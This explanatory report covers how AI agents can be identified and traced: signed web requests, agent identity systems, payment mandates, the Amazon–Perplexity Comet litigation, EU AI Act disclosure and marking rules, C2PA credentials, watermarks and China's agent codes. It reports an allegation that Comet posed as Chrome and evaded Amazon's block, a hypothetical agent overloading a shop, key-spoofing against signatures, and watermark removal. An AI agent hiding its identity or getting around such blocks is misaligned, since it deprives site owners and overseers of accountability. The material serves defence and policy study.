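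Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. A website could use the signature to check that a request came from OpenAI's product, which is strong evidence against an impostor. But the signature did not identify the user or session responsible, so a site would still need OpenAI's help to trace one instance. The index did not test the agents, and Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments from the developers of only four, so some agents may have identified themselves in ways their developers had not documented.

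In March 2026, slides from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, listed related work at seven standards bodies. In July, He and colleagues reported that the Chinese system was complete and in internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter.

Companies have more options for tracking their own agents. Microsoft now sells Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in the same system that companies use for their staff. Microsoft compares each identity to the number stamped on a car. The product also works with agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Administrators create agents from a template, or "blueprint", that sets their permissions, and Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint stops every agent created from it.

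Each agent can also have a sponsor, the person or group responsible for it. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that an administrator can look up an agent's sponsor, or all the agents a person sponsors. If the sponsor leaves the company, the software can transfer the role to someone else. The price-alert firm could use this system to quickly find the employee in charge of PriceHelper and stop every copy. The owner of the lens shop has no access to the firm's records and would first have to find out which firm to call.

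## Signed web requests and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

If PriceHelper signed its page requests, the owner of the lens shop would have a way to find the firm behind it. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing Web Bot Auth, a common method for signing such requests. It lets a website check where a request comes from even if it has never dealt with the sender. Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, describe the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, which the IETF group adopted as its working draft on 1 September 2026. The details may still change.

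Meunier and Major explain why the existing ways for an agent to identify itself are not enough. An agent that uses an ordinary browser may need to name that browser in the user agent text so that pages display properly, which makes it hard to name itself there too. Its company could buy network addresses, but these are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. The company could also agree on a password with each website, but that is impractical for an agent that may visit any website.

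### How an agent signs a request

For PriceHelper, the scheme would work like this:

1. The price-alert firm generates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, at a fixed place on its website.
2. Before PriceHelper asks for a page, its software lists the parts of the request that it will sign. The format comes from RFC 9421, a 2024 IETF standard for signing web messages. The list must include the shop's domain name and the address of the key directory.
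3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key, and signs all of this with the secret key.
4. The shop's server reads the directory's address in the request, fetches the public key and keeps a copy, so that it doesn't have to fetch the key again for every page.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are in order, it records the visit under the directory's address and applies whatever rule the owner has set for that address.

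A signed request would look roughly like this, with shortened codes and simpler punctuation:

```
GET /lenses/50mm HTTP/1.1
Host: lens-shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="pricehelper.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");
                 created=1789812000; expires=1789812060;
                 keyid="7Qm2..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k3Zt9...:
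```

The top two lines are the same request any browser would send for a page about a 50 mm lens. The Signature-Agent line gives the location of the firm's key. The Signature-Input line lists the signed parts, where "@authority" means the shop's domain name. Its times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and they make this signature valid for one minute on Saturday 19 September 2026. The last line is the signature itself.

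The parts of a request that an agent signs determine what someone who intercepts it can do with the signature. Meunier and Major require only the website's name and the directory's address, and recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until such a signature expired, a thief could attach it to requests for any page on the same site. PriceHelper's signature also covers the page's path and the method (GET, which asks to read a page), so a thief could only repeat the same request for up to a minute. An agent that submits an order has to add and sign a digest of the order form, because the signature does not otherwise cover the form's contents.

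PriceHelper's identifier is the address of its key directory, so the firm can replace its keys regularly and websites will still recognise it. Any sender can write that address in a request, so the server has to fetch the key from the address and remember which address each key came from. Otherwise, a rogue agent could get the server to store a key from the agent's own directory, then sign with that key while naming PriceHelper's directory, and the server would blame PriceHelper.

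Fetching keys is risky because an attacker can name a directory that answers very slowly, sends an enormous file or sits inside the shop's private network. The server therefore needs limits on what it fetches. A small shop would probably leave the checking to a company that already filters its traffic, which the draft allows. Cloudflare sells such filtering, so it stands to gain if websites come to depend on signatures.

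If a thief copies the firm's secret key, the firm can remove the matching public key from its directory, but the protocol gives it no way to warn websites. A website that keeps its copy of the directory for a day, as in the draft's example, may accept the thief's requests until that copy expires.

### Whom the signature identifies

A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key for a certain web address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent. The address will usually belong to the company that sells the agent. They advise against tying a key to an individual person, because websites could use it to track that person, and suggest tying it to a company or a role such as "news-aggregator-bot" instead.

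| What the shop's server finds | What the owner learns | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature | Someone with PriceHelper's key sent the request | Limit or block PriceHelper, and write to the firm |
| A signature that fails the check | The signature has expired, uses the wrong key or doesn't match the request | Reject the request |
| A signature that the server cannot check, for example because the directory is offline | Nothing reliable about the sender | Treat the visitor like any unknown one |
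| No signature | Nothing, since the visitor may be a person | Treat the visitor like any unknown one |

If PriceHelper signs its requests, the shop's server can count all 200 requests a second together and start refusing them before the site fails, even if each of the 40 sub-agents has its own network address. The signature also gives the shop's owner a domain name, so the owner can write to the firm. The firm can then use the time and page of a request to look up which copy was responsible, while the customer who wanted a lens stays anonymous. The camera dealer sees the same identifier as the shop, so the two businesses can warn each other about PriceHelper. The pairwise identifiers in Hadfield and colleagues' system would prevent this.

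The scheme works less well if the firm wants to avoid complaints, because it can abandon its address and set up another for the price of a domain name. Meunier and Major do not try to stop this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A shop could give every new address a low limit and raise it after some weeks of good behaviour. That would make switching addresses less attractive, but it would also hold back honest newcomers.

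Individuals who run their own agents also have reason to hesitate, because every site the agent visits would see the same address. Meunier and Major say the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that is not meant to identify itself.

### How many agents sign

At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests, though that count predates the IETF group's draft. Programmers have written software for the scheme in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. Meunier and Major say that some live services still send an older form of the Signature-Agent line, but that most web requests carry no signature.

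They warn websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because the visitor could be a person, a harmless script or an agent hiding what it is. A website can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but doing this to every visitor would turn people away too, since ordinary browsers do not sign requests. The website therefore has to guess which visitors are agents and demand signatures only from them.

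### Signed approval for purchases

Operators have a stronger reason to sign requests that involve payments, because a shop or bank can refuse the transaction. But payments also require evidence that the customer approved the purchase, which Web Bot Auth does not provide.

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. The protocol uses the same kind of signed request. Visa vets the participating agents and keeps their public keys, so a shop can rely on Visa's check of the company behind the agent as well as on a domain name. The signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The request can also carry signed details that help the shop recognise an existing customer and take the payment.

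Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, focuses on the customer's signed approval, which Google calls a "mandate". Suppose the lens customer asks a shopping agent to buy the lens and stays to watch. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs the list of items and the price, and the customer confirms on a phone, which signs that exact basket. If the customer wants the agent to buy the lens overnight, they sign limits in advance, such as the model, a price below £400 and a purchase date before Friday.

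Mandates help decide who pays when an agent exceeds its user's budget or buys something the user had ruled out. Flanagan considers this problem perhaps the best reason to identify agents. If the mandate allows £400 and the receipt shows £450, the customer has good evidence that they didn't approve the purchase. If the purchase is within the limits, the customer will find it hard to deny approving it. A vague mandate settles much less, because approval for "a good portrait lens" covers hundreds of lenses, including some the customer would never have chosen.

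Neither payment scheme would have helped the lens shop on its Saturday, because PriceHelper was only reading prices and had nothing to pay for.

### How Comet presented itself to Amazon

Amazon's complaint about an AI agent differed from the lens shop's. Amazon knew which company had made the agent but objected that the agent did not identify itself when it visited Amazon's site.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can carry out tasks such as shopping. The appeals court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely* (2026), explains how the assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions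 for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers therefore communicate with the user's computer, which communicates with Amazon.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It alleged that Perplexity's Comet assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon also alleged in its complaint that the assistant appeared to be Google's Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within a day that got past the block.

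Comet's resemblance to Chrome is weak evidence of deception, because Comet uses Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and Meunier and Major give a good reason for an agent to present itself as Chromium. If Amazon is right that Perplexity released an update to get past a block, that is harder to explain innocently. With Web Bot Auth, the assistant could have kept the browser's name in the user agent text and identified itself in a separate line.

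Perplexity replied that an assistant acting for a user has the same permissions as the user and needs no separate identity. It said such assistants differ from crawlers that collect pages for a company's own purposes, and argued that websites should not be able to tell an assistant from the person it works for. This is a serious argument, because people already use software to fill in forms and read pages aloud without telling the website, and a website that can recognise an assistant can also refuse to serve the person who depends on it. But if an assistant orders the wrong lens without identifying itself, Amazon's records will show only that the customer placed the order. Amazon compared Comet to a food delivery service, which tells restaurants that it is ordering for someone else.

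Both companies also had money at stake. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an assistant that goes straight to the right product may never show its user an ad. Flanagan sees this as a challenge to the business model of many websites. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity, on appeal, accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Perplexity had invested millions of dollars in Comet and needed access to Amazon, the largest online shop, which could easily block an assistant that identified itself.

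### What the courts decided

Amazon based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both concern access to a computer without permission.

Earlier rulings had left room for argument. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that people with permission to use a computer break the CFAA if they take information from areas off limits to them, but not if they misuse information they are allowed to access. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Amazon's customer accounts are behind passwords, so *hiQ* did not settle Amazon's case. Amazon could point to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit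 held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given it permission.

On 9 March 2026 a district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems or creating accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The judge refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend it. The Ninth Circuit did so later that month.

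In April, Amazon called Comet's conduct "a textbook violation" of both laws, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). At a hearing in June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" if the court upheld the order, because Congress had passed the CFAA decades before AI agents became common.

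On 4 August a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the injunction. The judges concluded that Perplexity probably did not "access" Amazon's computers, because the user accessed them with the help of Perplexity's tool. The district court had focused instead on who gave permission. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. According to Retail Insight Network, the judges also found that the possible harm to each side and the public interest favoured Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

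The ruling pleased critics of a broad reading of the CFAA. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had already harshly condemned the district court's reasoning, and EFF welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct. But the judges limited the ruling to the evidence before them and said they were not setting broader principles for AI agents. They were also predicting who would win, since no court has tried the case yet.

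On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected the request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place. That ruling sent the lawsuit back to the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims. In the meantime, no injunction stops Comet's users from shopping on Amazon with the assistant.

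### What the ruling means for signed requests

The Ninth Circuit decided that an anti-hacking law probably did not give Amazon a claim against Perplexity over Comet's assistant. It did not decide that AI agents may hide what they are. Amazon can still try to detect and block the assistant, or enforce its terms against its own customers, although suing them would probably be bad for business.

The court identified the user as the visitor, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature would normally identify the company. These are compatible, because the user can visit a website using the company's product. But a company that wants courts to see its assistant as the user's tool may hesitate to sign every request in its own name, because a website could cite those signatures as evidence that the company itself was visiting.

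Signing Comet's requests would also be technically difficult. The browser runs on the user's computer, and a secret key stored in every copy would soon leak. Perplexity could sign each request on its servers instead, but then its servers would have to handle every request the assistant made. An agent that runs entirely on its company's computers doesn't have this difficulty.

PriceHelper is such an agent. The price-alert firm's rented computers contact the lens shop directly, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity would be harder to apply. But the shop's prices are public, and *hiQ* would make it difficult for the owner to argue that reading them was unauthorised access. The damage from the overload would give the owner a better argument than the visit itself.

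### What Article 50(1) requires

Amazon wanted an agent to identify itself to a website, while Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers disclosure to people. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

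The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, but not this rule. Within Article 50, it proposed extra time only for the marking of AI-generated content under Article 50(2).

Article 50(1) would probably not apply to PriceHelper's visit, because the agent exchanged data with a server and no person took part. If PriceHelper emailed the owner to ask about a lens, the owner would have a right to know that an AI had written the email. A sentence such as "I am an AI assistant" would be enough, even without the firm's name. Scott Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, but knowing this did not help him find the operator.

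The narrow rule is easy to follow without revealing anything about an agent's user. Since 2000, an EU directive on electronic commerce has required online advertising to clearly identify the person or company behind it, and lawmakers could go further than the narrow rule by extending that duty to messages from a company's agents. This would suit businesses like the price-alert firm better than private individuals, who may have good reasons to withhold their names.

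Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no country had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They write that the AI Act classifies risks but does not assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised, and that the United States has no federal law on AI identity.

### Delegation at the November IETF meeting

A task can pass through several companies before one of them contacts a website, a case that Web Bot Auth leaves to other work. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser to fetch a page. Her agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that also covers the agent's. The website can then verify that the browser passed on a request with her agent's signature, but it can't tell whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

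A session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco dealt with this missing record. Kühlewind (2026) had proposed the session with colleagues from Microsoft and elsewhere in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. She argues that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of what happened, but that when several companies are involved, they have no common way to connect a user's request, the handovers between agents and the final action.

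AUDIT's supporters want a standard format for audit records and a way to pass a shared reference along with a task. If PriceHelper passed a price check to a second firm, which passed it to a third, the third firm's record of visiting the shop would carry the same reference as PriceHelper's record of the customer's message, so an investigator could match them. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), the draft behind the proposal, aims to make it possible to reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intention to the action.

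In May, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" between the proposal and existing IETF groups, according to an email in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026). The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a session on 6 July. The basic scope of the work was still under discussion. The November IETF agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and reserved half an hour for discussing what a new working group should cover, with time also for privacy and the difference between logging and auditing.

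In her account of the meeting, Flanagan asks how much a service needs to know about a sub-agent that contacts it. She expects deciding when to use the new mechanisms and what information to pass along to be at least as hard as building them. If a record included the customer's original message, everyone in the chain would see far more than the lens shop needs to know.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes a much more demanding scheme, in which every request would carry a permanent identifier for the agent and another for its owner. The owner's identifier would lead to a legal name. Each record of an action would include a digest of the agent's previous record, so an investigator would notice if someone had removed or altered one in the middle. The scheme would give the shop's owner a name straight away, but it would also let websites connect everything a private person's agents did.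 It is one person's draft that the IETF has not adopted, and its June version expired on 3 December.

Both AUDIT and Hood's draft depend on the companies in the chain to keep records. If the third firm had kept none, the lens shop's search would end with that firm, and the owner could not learn that the task had begun with PriceHelper.

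## Signed outputs: Content Credentials and watermarks

A mark in an agent's output can help trace the agent even when the companies involved kept no records, because the mark travels with the picture or text and someone outside those companies can check it later. AI companies use two kinds of mark. Provenance metadata is signed information, attached to a file, that records how the file was made and what made it. A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself, such as in the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a letter.

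Suppose that a few days after Saturday's overload, PriceHelper emails the owner of the lens shop to offer a paid place in its price alerts. The agent attaches a lens picture it made with OpenAI's image model. The owner wants to know who is behind the email and whether the same people caused the overload.

### How a picture gets its credential

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Users see the result as "Content Credentials". Under the version that C2PA (2026) published in January, the lens picture would get its credential like this:

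1. OpenAI's software writes a series of statements about the picture, called assertions. They can record what created the picture and what edits followed, and can include a thumbnail.
2. The software computes a digest of the image file and adds it as another assertion. If anyone changes the image later, the digest no longer matches.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim with a secret key, and adds a certificate that names the key's holder.
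4. It can also get a signed time stamp from an outside service. The signature then remains usable after the certificate expires, because the time stamp shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.
5. It stores all of this in the image file.

Adding the credential changes the file, so a digest of the whole file would no longer match. The software therefore reserves a space for the credential, leaves that space out of the digest, and fills it in at the end.

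The owner can open the picture in a program that reads credentials. The program recomputes the digest, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of accepted certificate authorities. C2PA calls a credential "valid" if the signature is good and nobody has revoked the certificate, and "trusted" if the certificate also comes from an accepted authority. A forger could make a certificate in OpenAI's name and produce a valid credential with it, but not a trusted one. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that programs that check credentials must use C2PA's list to get C2PA's approval.

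If someone crops the picture in a compatible editing program, the program adds a second signed claim and keeps the earlier one. The program can delete an earlier assertion, such as where the photo was taken, but the new claim must declare the deletion.

### Whose name the certificate contains

The certificate names the signer, which C2PA defines as the holder of the secret key. The authorities on C2PA's list issue certificates for hardware and software, so the certificate usually names the company behind a camera, an editing program or an AI model. C2PA's *FAQs* say that a product must pass a security evaluation to get a certificate. They also say that the core standard does not support attributing content to people or organisations, because C2PA wanted to protect privacy as far as possible.

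OpenAI's image software has passed this evaluation. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for programmers, includes a sample result that lists the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image", and the time of creation to the second. The owner of the lens shop would learn the model provider's name but nothing about the price-alert firm. The signer would be the operator only if the firm ran its own approved image software.

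The firm could add its name voluntarily. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes an extra assertion in which a named person or organisation uses its own key to sign references to the other assertions. If those references include the digest, nobody can move the firm's signature to a different picture. But an operator that expects complaints will leave this assertion out.

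A credential also doesn't show who sent the picture. A fraudster could save the firm's lens picture and attach it to another email, and the credential would still pass every check.

Someone who steals a signing key can use it to fake a credential. C2PA overlooks this in its *FAQs*, which describe faking a credential as infeasible because it would mean breaking current cryptography. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) includes the threat in its analysis, where the most capable attacker obtains a signing key on a budget of less than $50,000.

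### How a watermark hides in ordinary words

The text of PriceHelper's email has no image file to hold a credential, but C2PA has a method for embedding one in plain text. The embedded credential is lost if somebody retypes the words. A statistical watermark is part of the wording, so it survives retyping. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva call the "green list" method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues the dominant watermarking method for language models.

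A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word). At each step it gives every possible next word a probability. With the green list method, the software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. It then makes the green words somewhat more likely. After "used", for example, "lens" may be green and "camera" red, while after "cheap" it may be the other way round. Readers notice little, because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways. Where only one word fits, the model still chooses it, even if it is red.

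The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It works out the green half for each word and counts how many words fall into it. Unmarked text of 200 words would have about 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 is nearly 6 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance in about one in 100 million unmarked texts.

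Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 14 words in a 20-word message are green, the share is still 70%, but about one in 17 unmarked messages of that length would have at least as many green words. Editing also weakens the evidence. If edits to the 200-word text leave half of its words no more likely to be green than words in unmarked text, the expected number of green words drops from 140 to 120, and about one in 350 unmarked texts of that length would reach that count.

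OpenAI uses a text watermark called textGrain. OpenAI says the watermark forms a pattern in word choice, adds no hidden characters, and remains detectable after some edits.

### Why a watermark leads to a model and not to an account

A provider normally applies the same secret rule to everything its model writes, so PriceHelper's email has the same pattern as a student's essay written with that model. The provider could give each account its own rule, but the detector would then have to check a text against all of them. With a million accounts and one false match per 10,000 checks, any text would match about 100 wrong accounts. A stricter threshold would remove most of these matches, but it would require longer texts than a typical email. The provider would also hide a customer identifier in everything its customers wrote with the model, including anonymous letters to newspapers.

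Even so, knowing the model can help. The post attacking Shambaugh was easily long enough for a detector to find a watermark, and he could have used the result to work out which company's logs to ask about. This would not have worked if the operator had run an open-weight model on a private machine, because the operator could then have left the watermark out.

### What survives copying and editing

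Metadata is easy to lose, even by accident. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva write that taking a screenshot of a picture, or uploading it to a social platform that re-encodes it, is enough to separate it from its credential. Platforms re-encode pictures to save space, and the new file may lack the old one's metadata.

One remedy is to combine metadata with a watermark. OpenAI puts C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark into its images. It says the watermark can better survive changes such as screenshots, while the metadata contains more information. C2PA also allows a watermark to point to a copy of a lost credential, but this works only if someone stored the copy where the checking program can find it.

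Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva built a benchmark to measure how well such marks last. They generated 4,000 images, 4,000 sound recordings and 4,000 videos with publicly available models. They then put each item through six kinds of processing, ranging from ordinary compression and cropping to deliberate attempts to remove the marks. They compared four marking schemes on the resulting 72,000 samples.

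They propose that a legally adequate mark should remain detectable in at least 70% of marked items after six standard changes, while the detector wrongly flags no more than one unmarked item in 10,000. A detector that makes more mistakes than this soon becomes useless for finding rare items. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures have a watermark. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will find 99 marked pictures and flag 99 unmarked ones, so only half of the pictures it flags have a watermark. A detector that just meets the proposed standard will find 70 and wrongly flag about one.

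Watermarks are less likely to survive deliberate removal than ordinary processing. The paper cites earlier attacks that reduced detection below 50% for all three leading types of image watermark, and says that an attacker with moderate resources could carry them out. An honest firm's watermark will therefore often survive, but a fraudster with some skill has a good chance of removing one. This is a serious weakness for attribution, because the people most worth tracing have the most reason to remove their watermarks.

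### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. The marks must be machine-readable, and people must have a way to detect them. The marking must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act exempts help with standard editing and some systems authorised by law for fighting crime.

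The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, published on 24 July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Both groups must now comply. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives one later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection interoperable. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company such as the price-alert firm.

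A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. It generally requires several layers of marking, and the Commission has judged it adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Companies that don't sign it must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the authorities.

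Article 50(2) does not require the mark to name anyone. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a detector should report whether AI generated or altered the content, and providers need not keep a full history of the content. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code creates no obligations beyond the Act, so it cannot require the mark to name anyone either.

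### Where the rules do ask for a name

As worded, Article 50(1) only requires agents that deal directly with people to reveal that they are AI. The guidelines say that these agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", so that people can see where an agent's authority comes from and who is accountable. PriceHelper's advertising email would therefore have to name the price-alert firm.

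This is the closest EU rule to what the shop's owner needs, but it has weaknesses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) also states that they will apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. If PriceHelper wrote to the shop about a lens for its customer, the "person" could be that customer, whose name the owner doesn't need.

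A name in an email also doesn't prove who sent it. The guidelines encourage agents to identify themselves verifiably where feasible, and mention the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store signed statements about who an agent is and what it is allowed to do.

Article 50(4) requires a business that uses AI to write articles informing the public on matters of public interest to label them as AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed them and someone holds editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, a business relying on this exception should make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find.

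Private individuals have no such duty when they use AI for purely personal purposes. MJ Rathbun's operator could probably have relied on that exemption if the "social experiment" was a hobby.

### When the output is an action

The lens shop's trouble came from page requests, which the marking rule does not cover. The guidelines exclude an agent's web requests and browser actions because people don't normally see them. They also exclude messages that only other machines read, and source code, including its comments.

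| What the agent produces | Does Article 50(2) require a mark? | What might lead to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A picture sent to a person | Yes | An identity assertion, if the operator added one |
| The text of an email | Yes, unless it is only a word or two | The sender's domain name |
| A code change | No | The account that submitted it |
| A purchase made through a website | No, for the order itself | The payment record or a signed mandate |
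| A page request | No | A signature on the request |

These exclusions make sense for a rule about deception. People can mistake an AI-generated photograph for a real one, but the lens shop would have been harmed whether or not an AI had sent the requests.

Watermarks would not work well on actions anyway, because watermarking requires many equally good choices. A request for the page about a 50 mm lens can only be written one way, and an order for one lens allows no more variation. Code allows some, but much less than prose, because a program has to run.

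C2PA's method is also limited because its signature covers a file, which people can forward to others. A signature on an action must also cover the recipient and the time, as a signed web request does. Many email services sign outgoing messages with a key tied to the sender's domain. That signature would give the shop's owner better evidence of who sent PriceHelper's email than any credential in the attached picture.

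### Is a missing credential suspicious?

As credentials become common, people may start to distrust content without them. The World Privacy Forum warns that the mere absence of C2PA metadata can count against content when people use the system to judge what to trust.

Whether it is reasonable to distrust content without a credential depends on how often honest content has one. Suppose customers send the lens shop 100 AI-generated pictures and 900 ordinary photographs. If 60 of the AI-generated pictures have lost their credentials, and 855 of the photographs never had one because few cameras add them, then 915 pictures have no credential. About 7% of these are AI-generated, compared with 10% of all the pictures. In this case, a missing credential is weak evidence that a picture is real.

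The result is very different if an insurer gives its customers an app that signs every photograph. Suppose 891 of 900 honest claims then include signed photographs and none of the 100 fraudulent ones do. A claim without a signed photograph has a 92% chance of being fraudulent. The insurer can reasonably ask for more evidence on these claims, but it shouldn't reject them automatically, because nine of them are honest.

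Pictures and text on the open internet are much more like the shop's case than the insurer's. OpenAI says its public checker will find a signal only if OpenAI's tools processed the file and a supported signal remains. A negative result could therefore mean that the file came from an old camera or another company's model, or that the signal was lost in a screenshot or deliberately removed. Meunier and Major give websites similar advice about unsigned requests.

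General suspicion of content without credentials would also harm people who have good reasons to omit them. A witness who photographs police violence may not want to attach the time, place and type of phone to the image. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA recognises in its own study of possible harms that its system could cause people to lose control over their personal information and could suppress speech.

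### What the shop's owner would learn

The owner would learn nothing about Saturday from either technology, because the 200 requests a second contained no picture or text to mark. The email would be more useful. The picture's credential would lead to OpenAI. If the message was long enough and the owner had access to a detector, a watermark in the text would lead to the provider of the model that wrote it. If the agent followed the Commission's guidelines, the email would also name the price-alert firm.

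The owner could then write to the firm and ask about the overload. But only the name PriceHelper would connect the email to the shop's log, and anyone could have typed that name into the user agent field.

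## China's national identity codes for agents

The shop's owner could connect the email with Saturday's overload if both carried a number unique to PriceHelper and somebody had checked who was behind that number. China has begun to issue such numbers. On 26 June 2026, its market regulator announced GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part standard for how AI agents identify, find and work with each other.

According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), Part 1 of the standard sets out the general architecture, Part 2 covers identity codes, and Part 3 covers registration, accounts, credentials and authentication. The remaining parts cover how agents describe their abilities, find each other, interact and use outside tools. The ministry wants agents to be traceable, but most of the standard is about getting agents from different companies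 to cooperate. The ministry argues that foreign protocols such as A2A have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs.

### From registration to revocation

Suppose the price-alert firm does business in China and wants a code for PriceHelper. Following the ministry's outline, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The firm applies to an "identity registration service provider", the body that keeps the records.
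2. The provider verifies the application.
3. If PriceHelper passes, the provider opens an account for it, allocates an identity code and issues credentials that prove the code is PriceHelper's.
4. The firm registers a description of what PriceHelper can do, so that other agents can find it.
5. PriceHelper wants current prices from a camera dealer's sales agent. Before they exchange anything else, each checks the other's credentials. The dealer's agent then decides what PriceHelper may see.
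6. If the firm changes PriceHelper, the provider updates the record. The provider can also suspend the code, reactivate it or revoke it permanently.

Anyone can copy a code, so whoever receives one has to check the credentials as well.

As with website certificates, how useful the code is for tracing depends on what the provider verifies in step 2. The ministry's explanation does not list these checks.

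### What the code contains

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology describes the code as a hierarchical identifier that belongs to only one agent. A telephone number is also hierarchical, since its first digits identify a country and an area, and its last digits identify one line. In an invented example, an agent's code might be 86-0412-000873, where 86 stands for the country, 0412 for the registration provider and 000873 for the agent. Anyone who saw this code could tell which provider to ask without searching a national list of agents.

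The ministry has not said that the code contains the operator's name, and its explanation does not list the code's fields. The provider's records could still link the code to the operator.

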